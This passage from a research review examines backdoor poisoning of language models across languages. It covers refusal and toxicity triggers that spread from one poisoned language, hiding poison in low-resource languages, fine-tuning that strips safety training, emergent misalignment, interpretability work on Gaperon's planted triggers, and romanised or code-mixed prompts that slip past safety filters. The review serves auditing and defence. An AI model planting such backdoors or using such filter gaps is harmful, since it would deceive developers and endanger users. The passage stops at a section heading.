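The highest rates come from an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. He et al. fine-tuned it on data in one language, poisoning 20% of the examples to make it refuse in the user's language. Poisoning French led to an average success rate of 99.5% across 12 languages, and poisoning Chinese to 99.7%. The older GPT-3.5 was less consistent. When the poisoned data was in Thai, the average success rate in the other languages was 3.7% on GPT-3.5 and 95.0% on GPT-4o.

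The paper's best-known result, an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, comes from a different test. He and colleagues kept the request and the trigger in the language they had poisoned, either French or Chinese, and changed only the language of the requested answer. The success rate was above 98% for every answer language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7% with French poison and 88.7% with Chinese. This shows that GPT-4o can express the planted refusal in 26 languages, but the evidence that it recognises a translated trigger covers only 12.

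He and colleagues give strong evidence that the model was not relying on the trigger's original wording. They rewrote the trigger in four ways, such as "This topic captures my attention", and translated each version. The success rate stayed above 95%. However, they report no tests of near misses, such as "I find this topic dull" or an unrelated remark at the end of a request. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether the model learned the meaning of the sentence or a looser rule about closing comments.

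Broader triggers also spread to other languages. When the trigger was the name Obama, GPT-4o refused almost every time, even in languages that write the name in another script. When it was the topic of sport, BLOOM produced the hateful reply to 78.0% of German requests and 98.5% of Japanese ones, compared with 0.0% and 8.0% for the translated sentence. A topic appears throughout a text, which may make it easier to recognise in a language the model handles poorly. But He and colleagues built both the poisoned examples and the test requests from sports news, so the model may have learned to react to news reports of any kind. The rate was also only 9.0% in Indonesian, one of the two poisoned languages, which the researchers don't explain.

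### X-BAT: a toxicity classifier in six languages

Beniwal and colleagues found much less transfer. Their attack, X-BAT, makes a model label neutral sentences as moderately toxic when they contain a trigger. The attacker poisons data in only one of six languages. The table gives the success rates of the trigger "cf" with 800 poisoned English examples, 3.3% of the training set. The last column is the average over all 30 ways of poisoning one language and testing in another.

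| Model | English | German | Portuguese | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Average transfer, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 45.4% | 36.2% | 14.0% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 92.6% | 66.4% |

Beniwal and colleagues report higher averages (13.5%, 18.4% and 71.6%) because they include the poisoned language. Nearly all of the 13.5% for Aya, a model designed for multilingual use, comes from that language, and the backdoor hardly spread to others.

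Transfer could also work in only one direction. On Gemma, poisoning English gave a 92.6% success rate in Hindi, while poisoning Hindi gave 0.4% in English. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that the spread depends on the model's architecture and on how much of each language was in its pre-training data, not on whether the languages share a script.

The trigger's script mattered in one case, however. Writing the trigger "cf" in Devanagari instead of Latin letters cut the backdoor's success rate on Hindi text from 92.6% to 0.4% in the Gemma model poisoned in English. Beniwal and colleagues state that the two triggers differed by less than 1%, but that isn't true of this model. "cf" has no meaning to translate, so the backdoor could spread only through the shared token, and changing the script removed that token.

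Adding more poisoned examples sometimes reduced transfer. With 1,000 poisoned English examples instead of 800, the success rate in German fell from 45.4% to 3.2% on Llama and from 99.6% to 2.4% on Gemma. There is no obvious reason why 200 more examples should confine a backdoor to one language. Beniwal and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data and report one figure for each combination of model, language and number of poisoned examples, so the sudden changes may reflect differences between training runs.

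The accuracy scores support the same conclusion. Llama's accuracy on clean English text fell from 86.2% without poison to 67.8% with 800 poisoned English examples, a loss that a developer would probably notice. Its accuracy in German fell from 65.5% to 55.0%, so part of the 45.4% success rate there may be due to the model getting worse at the task overall. Gemma's accuracy in English rose from 64.8% without poison to 86.5% with it. Poison is unlikely to have caused this improvement. The unpoisoned Gemma model was probably badly trained, which makes it a poor baseline.

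### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of poison explains little of the difference between the two studies. Beniwal and colleagues' percentages imply about 4,000 training examples per language, so 800 poisoned examples make up a fifth of one language's data, the same share as in He and colleagues' main experiments.

The choice of model explains much more. Both studies tested a Gemma 7B model and an 8B model from the Llama 3 family, and in both the backdoor spread widely on Gemma and much less on Llama. The contrast between 99% on GPT-4o and almost nothing on Aya Expanse 8B involves two models that were each tested in only one of the studies. He and colleagues also found that transfer increased with model size. The average success rate for refusals in the user's language was almost twice as high on BLOOM 7.1B as on the 560-million-parameter version.

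The triggers also differ. A capable model can recognise the meaning of a sentence such as "I like this topic" in translation, while "cf" is only a token. The task may matter too. Beniwal and colleagues' training data included clean examples in all six languages, so the planted label had to override a correct one that the model had learned in each language. When the request is for a story or a summary, there is no single correct answer for a refusal to override.

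Another possible reason GPT-4o generalised is that its fine-tuning data contained only one language. BLOOM and the X-BAT models were also trained on thousands of clean examples in the other languages. None of these contained the trigger, but they may have strengthened the association between those languages and normal behaviour. He and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o on a mix of poisoned data in one language and clean data in others, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

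The effect of the tuning method is harder to assess. He and colleagues updated all of BLOOM's weights, following the recipe for Alpaca, an early open assistant. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Neither study compared the two methods on the same backdoor. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a 2026 Cohere Labs community project, shows that LoRA settings can matter a lot when a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples. In its tests on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply after 50 examples with one setting but stayed much lower with a weaker one.

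For their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues repeated a simplified version of TuBA on three models with one to four billion parameters. They poisoned 200 of 2,000 examples in English or Chinese so that answers would mention McDonald's. The success rate was 0% in all 24 tests in an unpoisoned language. Li and colleagues suggest that small models represent different languages too separately for a backdoor to spread. But the attack often failed in the poisoned language as well. On the three-billion-parameter Llama model, English poison worked at most 1.0% of the time in English, so its failure to spread is weak evidence about transfer between languages. The Chinese poison worked better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is more informative.

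### Whether safety is lost in every language at once

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger, and researchers have studied how such changes spread between languages for longer than they have studied the spread of backdoors. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, all in one language. Afterwards, the models gave far more harmful answers in all nine languages tested, including Bengali and Tagalog, and could still answer ordinary questions in them.

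Poppi and colleagues attribute this to safety information that doesn't depend on language. They identified the fifth of the weights that mattered most for the change, and copying only these from the harmful model into the original was enough to undo its safety training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, later found a much smaller set of components that support refusals in both English and other languages. Disabling them raised the share of requests to which Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers in a non-English test from 18.1% to 27.6%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components made almost no difference. Most harmful requests still failed, so these shared components are only part of what keeps the model safe.

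Removing an existing safeguard across languages is probably easier than spreading a new backdoor across them. The model already refuses in many languages, and if one shared mechanism supports all those refusals, damaging it affects all of those languages. A backdoor also requires the model to recognise the trigger in each new language.

Training on harmless data can have much less uniform effects across languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 everyday examples in English or one of eight translations. After training on the Portuguese version, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But training this model in languages other than English generally reduced its compliance with harmful requests in English. A developer who tested only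 in English could have concluded that the Portuguese training had made the model safer.

### Whether safety training carries over

The opposite change, from unsafe to safe, also spreads. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training models on English data to produce less toxic text also reduced toxicity in other languages. The effect tended to be stronger in languages whose sentences the model could better match with their English translations, which is further evidence that models represent meaning in a way that is shared across languages.

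Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured how complete the effect is. They started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled, then retrained them to refuse, using either English examples alone or examples in 12 European languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

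| Model and test language | Before retraining | English examples only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of 12 languages | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average of 12 languages | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Their results support this for the larger model, but on the smaller one, English alone did slightly better than all 12 languages together, using a twelfth of the data. Both models had learned to refuse before someone disabled this ability, so the English examples may have partly restored old refusals in Slovak and Slovenian instead of spreading new ones.

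Safety also varies by language in models whose original safety training is intact. In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag reported in *How I Aligned Your Model* that Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) links such gaps to how models represent harmful prompts, which in the languages it studied were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that harmful English prompts produce. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a backdoor planted in English might also fail to reach these languages.

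### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow subject sometimes changes its behaviour far outside that subject. Betley et al. (2026) describe this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Nature*. Models they fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, although the models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, tested whether this also crosses languages. It trained Tiny Aya models on insecure text in English and evaluated them in eight languages, including Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behaviour appeared in all eight, but it was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction associated with misalignment, as the account based on shared meaning would predict.

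Confidence in this result depends on how robust emergent misalignment is, and it may be less robust than it first appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but this reversal mostly disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. The internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany the bad behaviour either. Superficial differences could also distort a comparison between languages, for instance if a model gives shorter answers in Yoruba than in English.

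### Poison in a language that nobody checks

Because backdoors can spread between languages, an attacker can hide poisoned examples in a language that few of a dataset's reviewers can read. He et al. point out that existing filters for bad training data work poorly in low-resource languages. In their tests on BLOOM, poisoning the training data in any one of five other languages made the model refuse more than 40% of the English requests that contained the trigger.

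Suppose that an attacker poisons 1,000 Thai examples in a set of 60,000 that covers 12 languages. A reviewer who reads only English examples will never see the poison. One who reads 50 examples chosen at random from the whole set has a chance of

$$1 - \left(\frac{59}{60}\right)^{50} \approx 0.57$$

of coming across at least one poisoned example. But if this reviewer can't read Thai, a polite refusal will look like any other answer. Someone who reads Thai and checks 50 Thai examples is almost certain to find several, because a fifth of them are poisoned.

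Whether the poison reaches English depends on the model. Thai poison spread to almost every language on GPT-4o and almost none on GPT-3.5. At the 3.3% dose, Hindi poison succeeded less than 5% of the time in English on all three X-BAT models. If the poison spread further on GPT-4o because that model is better at many languages, the stronger models that have replaced it are probably at greater risk, but none of these studies tested one.

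### More places to see the backdoor

A backdoor that spreads to other languages is also easier to notice. Suppose users send a model a million prompts, 4% of them are in French, and one prompt in 10,000 happens to end with a remark like the trigger. A backdoor confined to French would fire by accident four times, while one that works in every language would fire 100 times, including for some users writing in languages the developer's staff can read.

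Auditors benefit in the same way. If they suspect a particular Thai sentence, they can try its English translation and judge the answers themselves. They don't need the exact wording if the model responds to paraphrases, as GPT-4o did. A normal answer in English is only weak evidence that there is no backdoor, since many backdoors in these studies stayed in one language. For a meaningless trigger like "cf", the auditor should keep the original characters, because the backdoor may not activate when the trigger is written in another script.

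An attacker who wants to harm only one group of users, as in *BadLingual*, needs to keep the behaviour from spreading to other languages. This is easier if the training data favours different behaviour in different languages, as it did in that attack.

Triggers made of language switches may be the least likely to spread. Neither He and colleagues nor Beniwal and colleagues tested one, but Zheng and colleagues found that their CL-Attack backdoor stopped working completely when they replaced one of its three languages. Translating a sentence preserves its meaning, which the model's languages share, but translating a whole text into French removes any switch from English to German. An auditor therefore can't expect a backdoor in one language pair to show up in another.

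## What happens inside a model when a language trigger fires

Attack success rates show that a model has learned a trigger, but not how the trigger leads to the planted behaviour. The most detailed evidence on the mechanism comes from Gaperon, a family of openly released French–English models from the French research institute Inria. Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted two harmless triggers during pre-training so that other researchers could study them (*Gaperon*, 2025). A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and a different three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

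Both phrases are fixed-token triggers. A Latin phrase in an English text is a change of language, but its wording was the same in every poisoned example. The relevant switch here is in the model's output, whereas in Lackner's attack and CL-Attack it is in the input. Gaperon can therefore show how a model processes a specific foreign phrase, which may differ from how it would recognise a pattern of switching with no fixed wording.

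Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned examples for each phrase. In each one, an English text breaks off, the phrase follows, and the text continues in French or German. The models saw each example once among two to four trillion tokens. In tests on 1,000 new web documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time on the 1.5B-parameter model, 98.9% on the 8B model and 99.3% on the 24B model. The German trigger was almost as reliable.

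Apertus, another open model family, has a planted trigger for German replies, but its training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger did not work reliably in early tests, probably because 50 examples are too few at this scale.

### Restoring one part of the model at a time

Gaperon 8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers and updates these vectors in 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to give every possible next token a score, called a logit.

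Activation patching tests which of these parts matter for a behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher first runs the model on this prompt and stores its activations, the numbers its parts produce. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", and runs that second prompt again with the output of one part replaced by the stored version. If the model now answers "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

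Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gaperon 8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Their first run used an English text that ended with the French trigger. In the second, they replaced the trigger's vectors with random noise, which removed the preference for French. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one part of the model. They measured the preference for French as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. With this difference written as LD,

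$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. Suppose that restoring one part raises it from −0.9 to +3.1. The recovery is then

$$\frac{3.1 - (-0.9)}{5.5 - (-0.9)} \times 100\% = \frac{4.0}{6.4} \times 100\% = 62.5\%$$

The 62.5% figure does not measure the part's share of the computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, because that output already reflects the head's contribution. Restoring only the head's output does not recover it, because the neuron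 still lacks the word "Peace".

Restoring a part therefore tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. To test whether a part is necessary, the researcher disrupts it in an otherwise intact run.

### How the model assembles the phrase

The three Latin words make up nine tokens. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the vectors of all nine, nearly the full preference for French returned from the first layer onwards. Restoring only the vector at the last position had little effect in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7, where attention heads gather the information from the separate tokens into the last one.

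No single attention head is responsible for the effect. The researchers tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and the strongest recovered only about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, no head had a noticeable effect.

The exact starting layer is less certain, because random noise is a crude way to remove a trigger. In six of ten cases the researchers inspected, the noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense instead of English. Zhang and Nanda had warned of this problem. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31 hardly changed, but at layer 3 it was 47% instead of 1%. They think the gap arose because the noise disrupted the heads in the next few layers. Layer 3 may matter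 more than it appeared to in the original experiment.

The trigger usually still worked when its words were reordered. Its original order worked 98.9% of the time, and four others worked between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time. Only the complete reversal was clearly worse, at 69.8%. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries weakened it much more. The logits favored French for only 12% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of those with the intact trigger.

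Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add the three results. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, word order would make little difference. This doesn't explain why reversing the words worked less well, and they can only suggest that it puts the words in positions that later heads weren't trained to handle.

The training data also did little to make the model learn the order of the words, because all the poisoned examples had them in the same sequence and presumably no clean text had them in another. CL-Attack's backdoor depended much more on order, and it stopped working completely when Zheng and colleagues changed the order of the languages. An auditor can't assume that either result will hold for another trigger.

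### A signal that language probes miss

After layer 7, the French output depends on the vector at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues replaced this vector with its corrupted version, one layer at a time, and left the rest of the run intact. The preference for French disappeared whichever layer they chose. This is unsurprising for the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. The result is more informative for earlier layers, because later attention heads could still have read the trigger's other tokens but did not restore the preference.

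To find out what this signal looks like, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of the model's internal vectors, $x$, and computes a weighted sum of its numbers:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. Training sets the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ so that French text scores above 0 and English text scores below 0. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. But they classified the text with the trigger as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. For that text, the probability of French rose to about 1 only at the last layer.

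A probe can miss a signal that affects the output. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and the probe uses only the first, so $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$.

| Text | Vector | Probe's score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | (−3, 0) | −3 | English |
| Ordinary French | (3, 0) | 3 | French |
| English with the trigger | (−3, 4) | −3 | English |

The trigger has changed only the second number, which the probe ignores, but a later part of the model can still use that number to produce French. The trigger's signal is orthogonal (at a right angle) to the direction that separates French from English.

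Kulumba and colleagues propose that the trigger signal in Gaperon is orthogonal to the direction that separates natural French from English, but their own check did not confirm it. At each layer, they subtracted the English vector from the French one for each of the 30 sentence pairs. The differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems hidden, the natural French direction is poorly defined. The researchers acknowledge that those layers have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and they treat the patching experiments as their main evidence. The paper's abstract and conclusion still present the orthogonal signal as a finding, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

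The probes also learned from only 60 sentences. Each sentence was represented by 4,096 numbers, so many directions could separate so few examples, and a probe trained on more text might have used a direction that revealed the trigger.

The probes may instead have detected the language of the text the model had already read, not the language it was about to write. The two were presumably the same in the probes' training sentences. In a prompt with the trigger, the text so far is mostly English, so "English" would be a correct answer. An English request for a French translation would be a useful comparison because it also leads from English input to French output, but without a backdoor. If the probes classified that request as English in the same layers, the way the trigger's signal is hidden would not be unusual.

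### Where the signal becomes French

Restoring only the output of the last layer's MLP recovered about 62% of the preference for French, by far the largest effect of any single part. Like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, this MLP depends on everything the earlier layers have done, so the result shows where the signal turns into French words, not where the model recognises the trigger.

Attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, but this varied widely between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what that attention does. They add this to the largest effect to get 84%, and attribute the other 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But the ten strongest early heads recovered another 20% to 25%, which would bring the total above 100%. The percentages overlap because restoring an early part also changes the input to later parts.

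Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) identify a related limit in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Restoring parts one at a time generally can't show whether one part's effect would stay the same if another part changed. They tested for this by changing two heads together in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, and the second head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Nobody appears to have run the same test on Gaperon's trigger.

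### Overlap with ordinary language heads

A backdoor could have a separate route through the model or use parts the model already needs for ordinary French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, presented at ICML. They studied all three sizes of Gaperon and made two lists of ten attention heads for each model and language.

To list the trigger heads, they compared English texts containing the real trigger with texts containing a fake one that had the same number of tokens. They restored each head's average output from the runs with the real trigger and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. To list the language heads, they used no trigger and compared a French or German text with its English version in the same way.

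The Jaccard index measures how far two lists overlap. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten heads have five in common, there are 15 different heads in total, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Lasnier and colleagues found values from 0.18 to 0.43, which correspond to between three and six shared heads. On the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. This model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share

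$$\frac{10 \times 10}{1{,}024} \approx 0.1$$

heads on average. The overlap is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Many of the same language heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

However, the overlap is less surprising given that both lists rank heads by how much they help the model produce the next French or German word. Heads that do this in ordinary text are likely to do it after the trigger too, however the model recognises the phrase. The overlap is good evidence against a completely separate route from trigger to output, but little evidence that a backdoor with another effect, such as a refusal or a wrong label, would also depend on language heads.

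Lasnier and colleagues also disabled the shared heads. For German, this lowered the probability that the models gave to the correct continuation, both with and without the trigger. For French, it made almost no difference on the 8B and 24B models. Their explanation is that Gaperon was trained on so much French text that it has other ways to produce the language. The shared heads therefore take part in the French backdoor, but the larger models do not need them.

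### How far the two findings agree

The studies agree most closely on the early layers. In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's information comes together at its last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, or roughly by layer 4. Kulumba and colleagues place most of this process in layers 3 to 7. The estimates are close even though the two experiments removed the trigger in different ways. Although the 24B model is deeper, the process also took place in its first four to seven layers.

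Both studies also find that the trigger eventually activates the parts of the model that produce ordinary French. They appear to conflict over the middle of the model, where Kulumba and colleagues found a signal that a probe doesn't classify as French. But the most widely shared head in the 8B model is in layer 27, just after the layers where the probes most clearly missed the signal. The Jaccard index also compares only which heads matter, and a head that normally helps produce French could respond to an unusual signal as well, so both findings can be true.

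Layer 17 is another possible link. Lasnier and colleagues found a head there that responded to both the French and the German trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues found that attention in this layer had the second-largest effect in their study. In their preliminary tests, disabling individual heads did not weaken the trigger enough to explain the layer's effect, so it is unclear whether the same head caused both results.

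The two studies share several authors and a model family, so their agreement is not an independent replication. Kulumba and colleagues tested only the 8B model and could not get usable results for German, which makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data.

*LLM Forensics*, by the same research group, helps explain how the two accounts fit together. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe an internal vector as a combination of a few features from many thousands. They looked for features active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They removed up to ten of these features at a time and checked whether the 8B model still switched to French.

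Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the output. In layer 15, removing such features from the attention or MLP outputs reduced the rate of French by at most two percentage points. Removing features from the vector that passes from one layer to the next reduced the rate from 82% to 3%. Adding one of these features to English prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. These are the best results from a search over many settings, and removing features found by another autoencoder at the same layer reduced the rate only from 89% to 28%.

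In the last layer, the selected features were mostly signs that the model had already chosen French, and removing them did not suppress the French output. This fits the idea that the middle layers carry a trigger-specific signal, which later layers convert into the ordinary state for writing French. It also means that a feature that could help detect the backdoor may be useless for removing it.

### What a switching pattern would require

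Gaperon's early heads can respond to nine particular tokens. With a trigger such as "the first three words are German", the tokens vary, so the model has to represent the words' language and position. Lackner's plots of internal clusters don't show which parts of the model represent these.

Activation patching could show which parts of a model respond to a language trigger. A researcher could run one of Lackner's backdoored models on two versions of a negative review, one with its first three words in German and the other with its last three. Both contain a switch, but only the first should activate the backdoor. If copying a part's activations from the first run into the second produces the false "positive" label, that part would carry information about where the German is. Replacing the German words with Dutch ones in the same position would test for information about the language instead.

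This experiment would also avoid the main problem with the overlap in Gaperon, which is that it could arise because the model is about to write in another language. Here the planted behaviour would be a wrong label, so a switch in output language could not explain why the trigger used ordinary language heads, if it still did.

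## What multilingual safety training and testing leave out

Even without a backdoor, models can behave strangely on mixed or romanised text, partly because developers and researchers do most of their safety work in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between research on English and research on other languages. Even languages with plenty of training data received little attention, and few papers studied a language other than English on its own.

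Even when a company tests a model in several languages, its report can hide differences between them. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results for harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. Without the extra instructions that the consumer app adds, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. This is one rate for all seven languages. If each had the same number of prompts and six of them scored 96%, the seventh would score only

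$$7 \times 94.67\% - 6 \times 96\% \approx 87\%$$

The overall rate in the app was 99.53%, which makes a low rate in any one language much less likely. The card lists Hindi but not the script, so it is unclear whether any of the Hindi prompts were in Latin letters.

Many products also have an input filter, a separate model that checks each prompt before the chatbot receives it. Developers often extend filters to new languages by machine translation. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers ten South Asian languages with translated English data and keeps the original safety labels. *CREST* (2025) trains a filter on data in 13 languages and is meant to work in 100, on the assumption that the training will carry over to similar languages. Translating an English prompt into Hindi normally produces a complete Hindi sentence in Devanagari, so this method adds few examples of Hindi mixed with English and written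 in Latin letters, such as "yeh movie bahut achhi thi" ("this movie was very good").

### How well models understand mixed text

Yang and Chai's CodeMixBench covers eight tasks and 18 languages. They built part of it by having GPT-4 Turbo replace words in English questions with words from another language. The table gives scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and each added language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

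| Questions | Share of Common Crawl | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 45.5% | 85.6% | 65.6% |
| German–English | 5.3% | 84.6% | 63.9% |
| Spanish–English | 4.6% | 86.3% | 55.0% |
| Hindi–English | 0.19% | 82.1% | 56.9% |
| Nepali–English | 0.04% | 76.7% | 49.2% |
| Tamil–English | 0.04% | 70.8% | 48.4% |

Both models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better, but the differences between languages are still informative. GPT-4o's score barely changed when the added language was German or Spanish but fell by about 15 percentage points when it was Tamil. The size of the drop also depends on the task. On school mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell only from 95.2% in English to 93.6% in mixed Hindi–English.

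These scores don't show whether mixing itself causes the difficulty, since a model that is bad at Tamil will also be bad at half-Tamil questions. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares English, Hindi and mixed Hindi–English. Llama 3.1's answers were free of hallucination 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in the mixed text. Without the Hindi results, the model's weakness in Hindi would have looked like an effect of mixing.

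The direction of mixing can also affect performance. Sheth and colleagues report in their survey that foreign words in English text tend to lower performance, while English words in non-English text often improve it.

### What filters miss

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent figures in *BanglaShield*. They used software to make a romanised and a mixed version of each of 10,245 Bangla prompts, changing only how the request is written. Six general models and three dedicated filters then classified the 2,049 prompts in the test set. The table shows how many of the 1,351 unsafe prompts they passed as safe.

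| Classifier | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (filter) | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (filter) | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard (filter) | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

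On average, romanisation reduced performance far more than mixing did, although Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on romanised text. The high rates in Bangla script are harder to interpret because there were no English versions for comparison, and about a quarter of the "unsafe" prompts are insults or prejudiced remarks that don't ask for anything harmful. The mixed versions were made by software that replaced about 40% of the words without following the grammar of natural code-switching, and nobody checked the results by hand.

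Including the neglected forms in training seems to help a great deal. Kabir and colleagues trained a small filter on all three forms, and it passed at most 1.0% of the unsafe prompts in any form. This figure probably makes the filter look better than it is, because most of the safe prompts are templated customer complaints, which are easy to tell apart from everything else. Comparing training sets gives better evidence. A version trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 out of 100 on that script but 39.4 on romanised text.

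Other tests also find large differences between filters. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 filters on several multilingual sets of prompts. One set contains code-switched prompts from Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), who found that models often complied with harmful requests in mixed language that they refused in English. The filters were graded by F1 score, which reflects both missed prompts and false alarms. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.85 on a set of ordinary multilingual prompts but only 0.56 on the code-switched set, while a filter from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 0.80 and 0.79. The two sets contain different requests, so mixing may not explain the whole drop for Qwen3Guard. But if the code-switched set were simply harder, the Nemotron score should have fallen by more than 0.01.

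Mixed prompts written by people may cause fewer errors than these figures suggest. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected such prompts for image generators and found that 2.13% passed a filter in their original form but not in English translation. This is a share of all the prompts, including harmless ones, so it isn't comparable with the Bangla figures. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), however, most models scored below 50% at detecting harmful text when given romanised instructions that mixed English with Indian languages.

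### Why the gaps exist

Scarce data is the most obvious cause, and the Common Crawl shares understate the problem because mixed text is only a small part of the text in each language. Inconsistent spelling makes the scarcity worse. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) cites both the shortage of training examples and the lack of a standard spelling for mixed Hindi–English. If a word has four common spellings, each will be rarer in the data than a single standard spelling would be, and a filter may learn to recognise only one or two of them.

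Annotation teams with little diversity also create systematic blind spots, according to *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed language. An annotator who reads only English cannot judge whether a Hindi phrase in the middle of a sentence is a joke or a threat, and a Hindi reader may not know the local slang. Translation can also introduce errors that the team misses. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found severe mistranslations in MultiJail, a widely used safety test in ten languages, although these explained only a small part of the differences between languages.

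Researchers have started to fill the gap. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), for example, tests safety in six written forms of Bangla but describes safety research for that language as sparse.

### Confused answers and harmful ones

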